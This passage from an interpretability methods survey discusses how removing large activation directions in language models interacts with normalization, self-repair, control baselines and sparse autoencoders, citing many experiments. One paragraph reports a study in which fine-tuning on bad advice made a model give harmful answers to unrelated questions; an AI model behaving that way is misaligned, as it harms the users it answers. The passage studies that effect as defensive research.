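*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports the same factor for removal after the last block, where only the final normalization and the output matrix remain. Removal there subtracts the direction's contribution from the original scores and multiplies the result by $1/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, where $\kappa$ is the cosine between the token's vector and the removed direction. The multiplication can't change which token ranks first, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. Rescaling alone can therefore change cross-entropy without changing accuracy.

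They also show what happens when the removed direction overlaps the average activation. Let $m$ be the unit vector along the average, let $\lambda$ be the cosine between $h$ and $m$, and let $w$ be the part of $h$ perpendicular to $m$. Then

$$\kappa = \lambda\,(v \cdot m) + \frac{v \cdot w}{\|h\|}$$

If the tokens' vectors cluster around $m$, then $\lambda$ is close to 1 everywhere and the first term is nearly the same at every token, so the edit subtracts a nearly constant amount from all of them, regardless of the text. An overlap of 0.8 gives a factor of about 1.7 at a typical token, even if the component along the direction barely varies between tokens.

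An ordinary average can suggest such an overlap where there is none, because a single huge value, like the one in the toy sequence, pulls the average toward $v$. Dang and Ngo divide each vector by its root-mean-square size before averaging, which stops a few long vectors from dominating.

When the overlap is real, one remedy is mean replacement, which subtracts the average coefficient. Another is to remove $m$ from the direction before the edit, but this can test a very different direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the cosine between PC1 and the ordinary average is 0.95, so removing that average from PC1 would leave a vector with only 31% of PC1's length.

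### Holding the normalization fixed

To separate the rescaling from the loss of the direction, one can record every normalization denominator in an unedited run and reuse it in the edited one. If $h'$ is the edited vector, the next block then receives

$$\frac{h'}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{h'}{\mathrm{RMS}(h')}$$

If the loss is high with the new denominators but normal with the recorded ones, the rescaling caused the damage. If the loss is high with both, the model probably needs the large value for something besides scale.

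This check is harder to interpret at a token where the direction makes up nearly all of the vector. In the toy sequence, the first token's vector would leave the frozen normalization at 1.5% of its usual length. An unedited model has no vectors that short at that point, so freezing the normalization replaces one unusual input with another.

It is also debatable whether damage from rescaling should count as a side effect. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that some outlier dimensions function to set the scale. If a direction does this, the model depends on it, and freezing the denominators would show what that dependence consists of.

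Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used frozen normalization in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences are like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads do the most to supply the name, and eight others are known to take over when those three are missing. The researchers removed the three main heads, then scored every other head by how much more its removal mattered than before.

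A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time with normal LayerNorm and 98.3% of the time with frozen denominators. With frozen denominators, the backups kept 81% of their increase in importance, while the average change among the other heads went from about zero to slightly negative. Rescaling had therefore made the backup effect harder to see rather than creating it. Before using the method, Gong and colleagues took the useful precaution of confirming that recorded values reproduced the scores of an unedited run to within 0.001.

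A more drastic option is to use a model without normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes how to fine-tune GPT-2 models so that a linear map can replace LayerNorm, with no substantial loss of performance. Removing a direction from such a model can't rescale the remaining directions. But the fine-tuned models differ systematically from the originals, so a direction might matter in one but not the other.

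### Later parts that compensate

Removing a component can also do too little damage, because later parts of the model offset the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect, $\mathrm{DE}$, is what its output adds to the score $z$ of the correct next token without passing through later blocks. If nothing later depended on the head, the score would change by exactly the change in the direct effect. They define self-repair as the difference:

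$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Part of it needs no later block at all. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalization's denominators before and after the removal, and no other component responds, then

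$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose that the correct token has a score of 15, that the head contributed 0.5, and that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the 2% change in scale leaves a drop of only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. Rescaling, which can make a large direction seem more important, can therefore also make a small component seem less important.

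Rushing and Nanda checked the normalization denominators for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The denominator shrank at 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, at 99% when they replaced it with its average, and at all of them when they replaced it with zero. They estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They advise researchers either to avoid zeroing or to freeze the normalization.

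Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a score and a later neuron, which depends on the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like compensation, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) extends this explanation to compensation in general. It argues that the later component already opposes the earlier one by a fixed coefficient in the unedited model, and that deleting the earlier component only removes that opposition. On this account, zeroing, averaging and resampling are the same intervention at different strengths. The paper tests the idea in four instruction-tuned models and in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small.

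If the coefficient is fixed, compensation should grow in proportion to the amount removed. When Gong and colleagues weakened the three main name heads in steps of 25%, the average size of the backup heads' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This nearly linear increase fits the prediction, but the experiment covers only one task in one small model.

Released opposition may be only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until they had almost stopped by the tenth removal. A second experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to certain later heads. This time the backup heads did not contribute more. Their response evidently depends on a longer route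 through other components, so an edit that cuts a single connection can fail to trigger it.

Compensation can be large. In the experiment on names, the three main heads together contributed 2.52 points to the margin between the right name and the wrong one, but removing them lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation among the heads therefore came from outside the known backups.

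To test whether the backups limited the damage, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the unedited run. The margin fell by another 0.57 points. Researchers can use the same check to test whether a component compensates for a removed large direction, by holding that component at its original output and measuring whether the loss rises further.

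Freezing all later blocks would be a mistake with a sink direction. The sink affects other tokens only through later attention, so removing it would seem harmless to them if every later block were frozen. The late block that normally cancels the massive value would also still write the opposite value, leaving a huge value of the wrong sign at the first token. Freezing only the components suspected of compensating for the removal is safer.

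### Removing early and restoring later

The early-block edits by Delisle and Tan, which remove PC1 from one feed-forward output and restore it at the middle layer, also help to show where in the model the damage arises. Layers in this table count from 0, losses are in nats, and the last column gives the share of the increase that the restoration undid:

| Model | Edited layer | Unedited | PC1 removed | PC1 restored later | Increase undone |
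|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 2.600 | 10.910 | 10.819 | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 2.579 | 10.111 | 10.381 | −4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 2.579 | 2.703 | 2.581 | 98% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 3.975 | 4.746 | 4.520 | 29% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 | 3.149 | 3.806 | 3.808 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 2.969 | 3.209 | 3.028 | 75% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 2.969 | 3.121 | 2.980 | 93% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the PC1 coefficient probably fails because attention heads without a sink have already copied content from other tokens, when they would normally have added little. Restoring one coefficient can't remove that content from the stream. Replacing the coefficient only in the middle of the model also raises the loss, so the failure doesn't show that the second half of Llama can work without PC1.

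In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, restoring the coefficient undoes most of the increase, so the blocks that ran without it did little lasting harm. Most of the damage from the early edit must arise in the second half of the model, which uses the coefficient that the early block helped to write.

Restoration undoes 29% of the increase in Pythia-160M and none of it in Pythia-1.4B, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome. The two Qwen edits are only one layer apart, yet restoration repairs almost all the damage from the second and makes the damage from the first slightly worse. After the first edit, the restored vector has a normal PC1 coefficient but an abnormal remainder, and later blocks may handle that combination badly.

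As in GPT-2, editing one early block can fail to show that the two Gemma models rely on PC1. Removing PC1 from the output of either of the early blocks that write most along it changed the models' loss by at most 0.012 nats, far less than replacing PC1's coefficient in the middle of the model did.

Another run tests the code by restoring the coefficient immediately after removing it, which Delisle and Tan also tried. If no other block has read the altered stream, the loss should return to its original value. If it doesn't, the edit has changed something else.

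### Clamping the same dimensions at every layer

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B write their massive activations in several stages. These activations concentrate the tokens' vectors in very few directions. Blocking one stage weakened this concentration, but eliminating it required blocking all of them.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, dealt with rewriting by clamping three massive dimensions at every layer, which means setting them to zero or to the layer's median each time. The experiment compared three models and measured the average share of attention that went to the start marker:

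| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention to start marker before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18 nats. All three models therefore depend on the massive dimensions, but the sink disappears only in Llama. Llama's attention spread over many tokens instead of moving to another single token. The entropy of its attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, roughly equivalent to going from an even spread over 4 tokens to an even spread over 47. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed.

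The loss rises by 4.5 nats in GPT-2 and 5.8 nats in Pythia-410M even though the sinks survive, so the disappearance of sinks can't explain the increase. A researcher who saw only the loss might have concluded that the three dimensions served the same function in all three models.

Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating the whole of each query and key, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. This explanation is plausible, but Llama is also far larger than the other two models and is the only one in the comparison with its architecture. The clamp covered only the top three dimensions, so other dimensions may have sustained the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

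The clamp does more damage than the other edits to Llama models. It causes an increase of 10.9 nats, compared with 8.3 for cutting the PC1 component out of one early block and 2.0 for replacing the PC1 coefficient in the middle. The exact differences mean little, because the figures come from two versions of Llama 3 and different texts, and Li used only eight sequences. But part of the gap is expected, because clamping affects every token, prevents later blocks from using the dimensions for anything else, and changes the scale at every normalization. At the last layer, it also removes those dimensions' direct contribution to the output.

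Llama's loss after the clamp is 14.1 nats, above the 11.8 that uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give, so missing information can't explain all the damage. The same was true of Mistral 7B after zeroing. Repeating the clamp with frozen denominators would show how much of the damage comes from rescaling. Clamping the three random dimensions can't show this, because they hold ordinary values and clamping them hardly changes a vector's length.

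## Choosing what to compare the removal with

Li's comparison with three random dimensions is an example of a control, a second edit that matches the tested removal in some respect, such as the number of directions. If the tested removal does more damage than the control, the property they share can't account for the difference. These are the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Control | How to build it | Explanation it can rule out |
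|---|---|---|
| Random directions, equal number | Draw $k$ random vectors and make them perpendicular | Removing any $k$ directions does this much damage |
| Lower principal components | Take the $k$ components ranked just below the tested ones | Removing any $k$ directions with above-average variance does |
| Random directions drawn from the covariance | Draw vectors that vary in the same way as the activations | Removing typical directions of variation does |
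| Top principal components | Take the top $k$, if another method chose the tested directions | Removing the most variance does |
| Edits of equal size | Move each token's vector equally far in another direction | Any change of this size does |

### Why equal number is not enough

Random directions are easy to draw, but they hold very little of the activations. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ random perpendicular unit vectors in a stream of $d$ dimensions. Since no direction is more likely than any other, the average of $UU^\top$ over many draws is $(k/d)\,I$, and therefore

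$$\mathbb{E}\,\|U^\top h\|^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\|h\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(U^\top C U) = \frac{k}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C)$$

On average, $k$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space hold $k/d$ of each vector's squared length and of the variance. For one random direction in Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, that share is 0.03%, whereas PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance.

Drawing more random sets of directions doesn't increase how much of the vector each set removes. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, 31 random directions hold on average 1.3% of a vector's squared length, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between draws. A thousand draws would give a very precise estimate of the effect of removing about 1% of the squared length. Removing more random directions at once doesn't help either, because reaching 90% of the squared length would take about 90% of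 the dimensions.

Amnesic probing removes the directions from which a property such as part of speech can be read, then measures the effect on word prediction. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues compared this effect with that of removing the same number of random directions, a control that is still common.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a speaker described as reckless from one described as careful, and selected up to four at each of three layers. Without any directions projected out during fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Projecting out the selected directions during fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number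 of random directions at the same layers gave 27.5%.

The random-direction control rules out the possibility that removing any four directions per layer would have the same effect. But four random directions among 5,120 dimensions hold only about 0.08% of the squared length, and the persona directions hold much more. As Nadaf acknowledges, the control therefore can't distinguish the persona directions from any others that the model "measurably uses". Nadaf did not run a control matched for usage, which would have distinguished them.

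Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and used it for all three fine-tuning seeds, so the repetitions measure variation in training but not between random subspaces.

Random directions can also have an effect. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along certain directions. This lowered the model's preference for harmful answers by 0.541 nats when the directions came from the misaligned models' weight changes, and by 0.149 nats when they were random. More than a quarter of the 0.541-nat reduction could therefore come from restricting the weights at all, regardless of direction.

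### Lower components and draws from the covariance

The principal components just below the tested ones are a stricter comparison than random directions, because the activations vary substantially along them. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 results, setting PC1 to its overall mean did about 90 times as much harm as removing a random direction, but only 2.8 times as much as removing PC2.

Lower components can't match the variance of a dominant one. In the middle of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 92% of the variance, so all the other components hold only 8%. Excluding the tokens with very large values may allow a closer match. In GPT-2, PC1 holds 4% of the variance when the first position is excluded, and a few lower components could add up to that. The comparison would then cover only ordinary tokens, so the edit should also leave the first token unchanged.

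Drawing directions from the activations' own covariance avoids having to choose particular components. With eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, principal components $v_i$ and independent standard normal numbers $z_i$, one computes

$$g = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\; z_i\, v_i, \qquad u = \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Each covariance draw mixes all the components but favors those with high variance. If no component dominates, a draw holds on average about $\sum_i w_i^2$ of the variance, where $w_i$ is each component's share. For example, if ten components in a stream of 2,304 dimensions hold 5% of the variance each and the others split the remaining half, a draw holds roughly 2.5%, more than 50 times as much as a uniformly random direction.

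When one component dominates, directions drawn from the covariance are mostly close to it. In the toy sequence with a variance of 69,763 along $v$ and 2,000 in all other directions combined, a typical draw has a cosine of 0.97 with $v$. Removing it would be almost the same edit as removing $v$, so the two would do similar damage. To avoid this, one can draw from the covariance that remains after projecting out the tested directions, $(I-P)\,C\,(I-P)$. But in the toy sequence only 3% of the variance remains, so no control perpendicular to $v$ can match the variance along $v$.

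The choice of baseline has already changed one conclusion about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, studied how much the model's predictions change when its activations move along different directions. SAE reconstruction errors had seemed to change the predictions far more than they should, but no longer did when compared with an improved baseline for the directions.

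*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to moves toward activations it produces itself than to moves in random directions. Uniformly random directions are therefore a weak baseline. The controls in the 2026 experiments below still match the number of directions or the size of the edit, but not the covariance.

### The top components as a control

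No set of $k$ directions captures more variance than the top $k$ principal components, so removing these components is a strict control when the tested directions come from another method. Deng and colleagues include a 24-component PCA control in their scaffold experiment. This kind of control isn't available when the tested directions are themselves the top components.

An experiment at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B illustrates why this control is useful. The experiment used 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each to find directions along which the activations change slowly from token to token. For most random directions and principal components, the value at one token was nearly unrelated to the value at the next. Values along directions fitted to change slowly could stay correlated for 17 tokens or more, and 31 of these directions accounted for about 80% of the excess persistence.

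Projecting out the slow directions almost eliminated this persistence, as measured along a separate set of slow directions fitted on other documents. Removing 256 random directions barely affected it, but removing the top 256 principal components reduced it just as much as removing the slow directions did. With only the random control, it would have looked as if the model kept long-range information specifically in the slow directions.

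The result is surprising because the two subspaces are mostly different. The top 31 principal components contain only 9% of the 31-dimensional slow subspace, compared with 1.3% by chance, and the median principal angle between them is 81°. The explanation is that a direction can be slow even if the components it mixes are not. Write a slow direction as $\sum_i a_i v_i$, and let $C_{ij}(\tau)$ be the covariance between component $i$ at one token and component $j$ at a token $\tau$ positions later. The slow direction's covariance with itself at that distance is

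$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, C_{ij}(\tau)$$

At $\tau = 0$ only the terms with $i = j$ contribute, because principal components are uncorrelated at the same token. At larger distances, the terms with $i \neq j$ can add up even though each component changes quickly on its own. Removing some components also removes the $i \neq j$ terms that include them.

A simpler explanation for the agreement may be that both 31-dimensional subspaces contain PC1, so removing either one also removes PC1. Removing PC1 alone, and then removing each subspace without it, would show how much of the agreement comes from this one direction. The experiment measured persistence only along directions fitted before the removal, so other slow directions might have remained. Searching for slow directions again after the removal would help find them. The experiment edited recorded activations and ran no later layers on them,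 so the result concerns the geometry of the activations and not the model's predictions.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared several choices of directions by their effect on induction, a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The "induction gain" is the loss on the first block minus the loss on the second, so it is large if the model copies well.

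Wang used the weights to find ten directions that many attention heads read from or write to, and kept the two that carry the most position information relative to token information. The table below shows the effects of projecting out these two directions at every layer. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, followed by the increase in loss, in nats, on ordinary text. The figures for random pairs are medians of five draws.

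| Model | Random pair | Two outlier dimensions | Top two principal components | Pair chosen from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2% / +0.1 | 57.5% / +4.2 | 87.4% / +7.0 | 92.3% / +1.6 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1.3% / +0.1 | 71.2% / +5.1 | 88.5% / +7.7 | 82.5% / +3.4 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.1% / 0.0 | −19.0% / +1.8 | 86.6% / +3.4 | 81.8% / +1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.0% / +0.2 | 35.4% / +2.4 | 42.0% / +3.8 | 95.8% / +8.1 |
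| Pythia-2.8B | 0.2% / 0.0 | 83.5% / +6.9 | 78.0% / +7.2 | 85.9% / +9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.2% / 0.0 | 36.5% / +8.4 | 84.5% / +8.2 | 89.5% / +8.6 |

Every removal except that of the outlier dimensions in GPT-2-large has a large effect compared with removing a random pair. Removing the top principal components destroys more of the induction gain than removing Wang's pair in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, and nearly as much in GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models. By induction gain alone, Wang's pair clearly stands out from the top components only in Pythia-160M.

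In the GPT-2 family, the loss on ordinary text distinguishes a removal that mainly damages copying from one that damages the model generally. In GPT-2, removing Wang's pair raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but on the first block only from 12.56 to 12.84, so the model lost little besides its ability to copy. Removing the top two principal components raised the loss to 18.40 on the first block and 16.84 on the repeated block, so it damaged the model's predictions generally, and most of the benefit of repetition was lost as a result.

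In the Pythia models, however, removing Wang's pair raises the loss on ordinary text more than removing the top components does. An increase of 8 nats or more leaves the model close to useless, so its failure to copy is no longer evidence that the pair has a specific role in induction. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the plane of Wang's pair has a cosine of 0.83 with a direction in the plane of the top two components. Some of the damage from removing the pair may therefore come from removing part of the same large direction.

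The top components and outlier dimensions nearly share a direction in five of the six models, with a cosine of at least 0.93. Their effects on induction still differ by 48 points in Pythia-6.9B and by more than 100 in GPT-2-large. Two pairs that share a large direction can therefore have very different effects. The negative value in GPT-2-large means the gain grew, because the loss rose on the first block and barely changed on the repeated one.

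Wang also tested removing the two main directions of the positional signal, to check that the method of choosing the pair wasn't just a more complicated way of finding them. Removing them destroyed at most 32% of the gain in four of the six models, but 68% in Pythia-6.9B and 87.9% in Pythia-2.8B, slightly more than removing Wang's pair did there.

Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because removing random pairs already destroyed between 60% and 98% of its induction gain. Very large values may be part of the reason. Removing $k$ random directions from a vector $h$ changes it by about $\sqrt{k/d}\,\|h\|$. The first token of the toy sequence has length 3,000 in 4,096 dimensions, so removing two random directions changes it by about 66. That is more than the length of the rest of the vector, which is 45, and nearly all of the change falls in the ordinary directions. In GPT-Neo, a single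 dimension holds 43% of the variance. But GPT-2 has an even more dominant direction, though only at the first token, and removing random pairs barely harms the model, so the size of the largest value can't be the whole explanation.

### Edits of equal size

One can also leave the other directions' variance aside and match how far the activations move. If $P$ projects onto the tested directions, the control adds a random vector of the same length as the removed part:

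$$h'_t = h_t + \|P h_t\|\,u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to the tested directions. The two changes must have the same length at each token, not just on average. In the toy sequence, removing $v$ moves the first token's vector by 3,000 and leaves the others unchanged. Spreading the same total squared change evenly over the 128 tokens would move each vector by 265, about six times the length of an ordinary token's vector.

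Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used random vectors of equal length to test a direction that controls the language of a model's output. The direction was the one among 150 principal components that best separated English from Chinese text. Adding it at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect in this setting.

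Srivastav also removed the direction by setting the activations' value along it to its mean. At the last layer, this lowered the share of Chinese characters in Chinese output from 89% to 18%. Effects at earlier layers were small. Srivastav attributes the last-layer drop to the model falling back on English, and does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary for representing language. The other 149 components would be natural controls, since the activations vary along them too.

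Two directions of equal length can produce removals of different sizes, because the size of a removal depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a fitted direction and a random direction "of equal norm", both unit vectors, at all 80 layers of a model. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behavior under study appeared about as often as without any edit. It is worth checking that the random removal has some effect, because a control that changes nothing is a poor test of whether the behavior is robust.

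Enlarging a random projection to match the size of the tested removal also turns it from a removal into an injection. Suppose the tested directions hold 97% of a vector's squared length and 31 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space hold 1.3%. The random edit must then be multiplied by about 8.5 to match. This reverses the sign of the random coefficients and makes them 7.5 times their original size, instead of setting them to zero.

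Adding a vector of the right length avoids this but leaves the original large value in place. Both edits move the vector equally far, but at the first token of the toy sequence, removal makes the remainder 67 times larger after RMSNorm, while adding a perpendicular vector of length 3,000 makes it 29% smaller.

A further control can hold the scale constant by moving the large value to another direction:

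$$h'_t = h_t - a_t\, v + a_t\, u$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to $h_t$ and $v$, moving the value from $v$ to $u$ doesn't change the vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before. A large rise in loss would then mean that the model needs the value in this particular direction, for instance because attention heads read from it. If the loss barely changed, that would mean the model mainly needs the value for its size. This edit moves the vector $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as removal does, so an equal-size control is still needed.

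*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) shows how strict equal-size controls can be. The study used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each prompt, Eliasof found the main patterns in how one layer's activations vary across token positions, kept the strongest 25% or 50%, and removed the rest. The controls were Gaussian noise and two kinds of random projection. Eliasof scaled each control so that, for every prompt, it changed the layer's activations by the same total amount as the removal, to within about 0.01%.

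At the layer where the activations were most concentrated in a few patterns, keeping only the top 25% lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. But the edit did more damage to the model's answers than every control in only two of the twelve combinations of model, benchmark and share kept.

The controls also gave different results. Eliasof measured how the last layer relates the answer options to each other. The tested edit disturbed these relations more than either random projection did, but Gaussian noise of the same size disturbed them slightly more than the edit at 25% and about equally at 50%. If the random projections had been the only controls, the removed patterns would have seemed to matter specifically for this measure.

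The experiment does not directly test a scaffold, because it removed the weaker patterns and kept the strongest. The patterns also run across tokens and are not directions in the residual stream. But the same method would work for large directions, and the results are a reason to include Gaussian noise among the controls.

### Draws, numbers of directions and held-out text

Even a well-matched control needs many draws. If $b$ of $N$ random controls do at least as much damage as the tested directions, a standard estimate of how often chance would do so is

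$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

With one draw, $p$ can't be lower than 1/2. With five it can't be lower than 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

Many experiments run each random control only once. *DV-Lens* (2026) reports that edits to model weights succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random edits matched in size to within 2.5%. The comparison covers thousands of conditions but uses only one random draw for each, and the paper notes that this does not measure uncertainty between draws. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also bases its random control on a single generation run.

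*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) compares the removal of directions related to empathy with five random removals. Only one of nine combinations of model and direction clearly differed from the random removals. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses far more random directions, 200 for each of three seeds, and does not select them by outcome. It tests whether models can report where in a text someone planted a concept in their activations. With random vectors of the same relative size, none of the three models answered correctly more than 6.7% of the time.

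The spread between random draws can matter more than their average. In another test, Wang disabled the 300 neurons in Pythia-160M whose outputs were best aligned with the main induction heads, which destroyed 4.2% of the induction gain. Five random sets destroyed a median of 0.9%, but one of them destroyed 17.9%, so the test doesn't clearly show that the chosen neurons matter. The result was clearer with 1,000 neurons, where the chosen set destroyed 37.1% and no random set destroyed more than 9.2%.

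A random control can also accidentally include part of what is being tested. Wang disabled a group of 443 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, which removed 97.1% of the induction gain. A control with the same number of heads in each layer removed 90.5%, but half of its heads came from the tested group because many layers had too few others. A control of equal size drawn only from the remaining heads removed 2.9%. The overlap had made the tested group look hardly more important than a random one. Random directions drawn from the activation covariance have the same problem when they reproduce PC1, so reports should state how much the control overlaps with the tested directions.

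The comparison should also vary the number of directions removed, because a single number can mislead. If removing the top direction causes nearly all the damage, removing 5, 10 or 24 will give about the same result, and the later directions will seem to contribute when they don't. A useful plot shows the loss against the number of directions removed, with one curve for the tested directions in order and one for each control. The tested curve can also start from the second direction, leaving the first in place.

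Wang removed two, three and four directions from the Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, the damage to induction was 89.5% with two directions removed, 85.2% with three and 86.1% with four, while the increase in loss on ordinary text grew from 8.6 to 11.4 and then 12.4 nats. Removing the additional directions therefore did more general harm without further reducing induction, the ability they were supposed to support. But in Pythia-2.8B, removing a third direction raised the damage to induction from 85.9% to 97.7%.

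Finally, the text used to choose the directions should be separate from the text used to measure the damage. Otherwise the chosen directions have an advantage over random ones, since they may fit accidents of that text. Srivastav found the language direction in United Nations documents and tested it on a separate translation benchmark. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, directions fitted separately to each half of the test items had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that they reflect something stable. For large directions, the held-out text should have the same sequence length and start markers as the original, since both affect how much of the variance these directions account for.

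## How sparse features represent a large direction

To test whether a model needs a large direction, one can project it out or delete the sparse features that reconstruct it, then measure the damage. The two edits can give very different results, because a sparse dictionary can reconstruct a single direction in infinitely many ways. Deleting one of these features often leaves most of the large direction in place and adds an error in other directions.

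### One direction, many decompositions

Delisle and Tan mainly trained TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest positive entries of $f$ and set the rest to zero. Every dictionary direction has length 1, so an entry's value equals the length of the vector it contributes.

Suppose that an activation consists of a single component of length 3,000 along $v$. A dictionary that contains $v$ itself needs one entry, with a value of 3,000. Another dictionary can use two directions that lie partly along $v$ and partly along some perpendicular direction $u$:

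$$d_1 = 0.6\,v + 0.8\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.6\,v - 0.8\,u, \qquad 2500\,d_1 + 2500\,d_2 = 3000\,v$$

Both reconstructions are exact. TopK doesn't favor either one, since it limits how many entries are active and not how large they are. The choice of $u$ is also arbitrary, so another training run might produce a different perpendicular direction $u'$. If $u$ and $u'$ are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between $0.6\,v + 0.8\,u$ and $0.6\,v + 0.8\,u'$ is only 0.36. Delisle and Tan count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, so by that test the two dictionaries share no features, even though both reconstruct the input exactly.

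The general version replaces 0.6 and 0.8 with $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ can be any angle between 0° and 90°. Each feature then has a value of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, where $a$ is the length to rebuild. The proof covers only activations that have no component besides the large one, but tokens with massive activations come close to this.

Here is what happens in the example when one deletes features:

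| Deleted | What remains | Error along $v$ | Error along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3000\,v$ | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$ | $1500\,v - 2000\,u$ | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ | Nothing | 3,000 | 0 |

Deleting $d_1$ creates a component of 2,000 along $u$, where the activation had none. This error grows as the features become less aligned with $v$. If each has a cosine of only 0.1 with $v$, each must have a value of 15,000, and deleting one leaves an error of about 14,900 along $u$, five times the length of the original vector.

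### The most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and 64 could be active at a time. They trained five dictionaries per model from different random starting points (two for the 70B model). They then ranked the features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction, and checked how many of the top 50 had a match in another run. The table gives the percentages with a match, and its last two columns anticipate two repairs:

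| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1-aligned features left out | Top 50, PC1 bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 38 | – | 84 |
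| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

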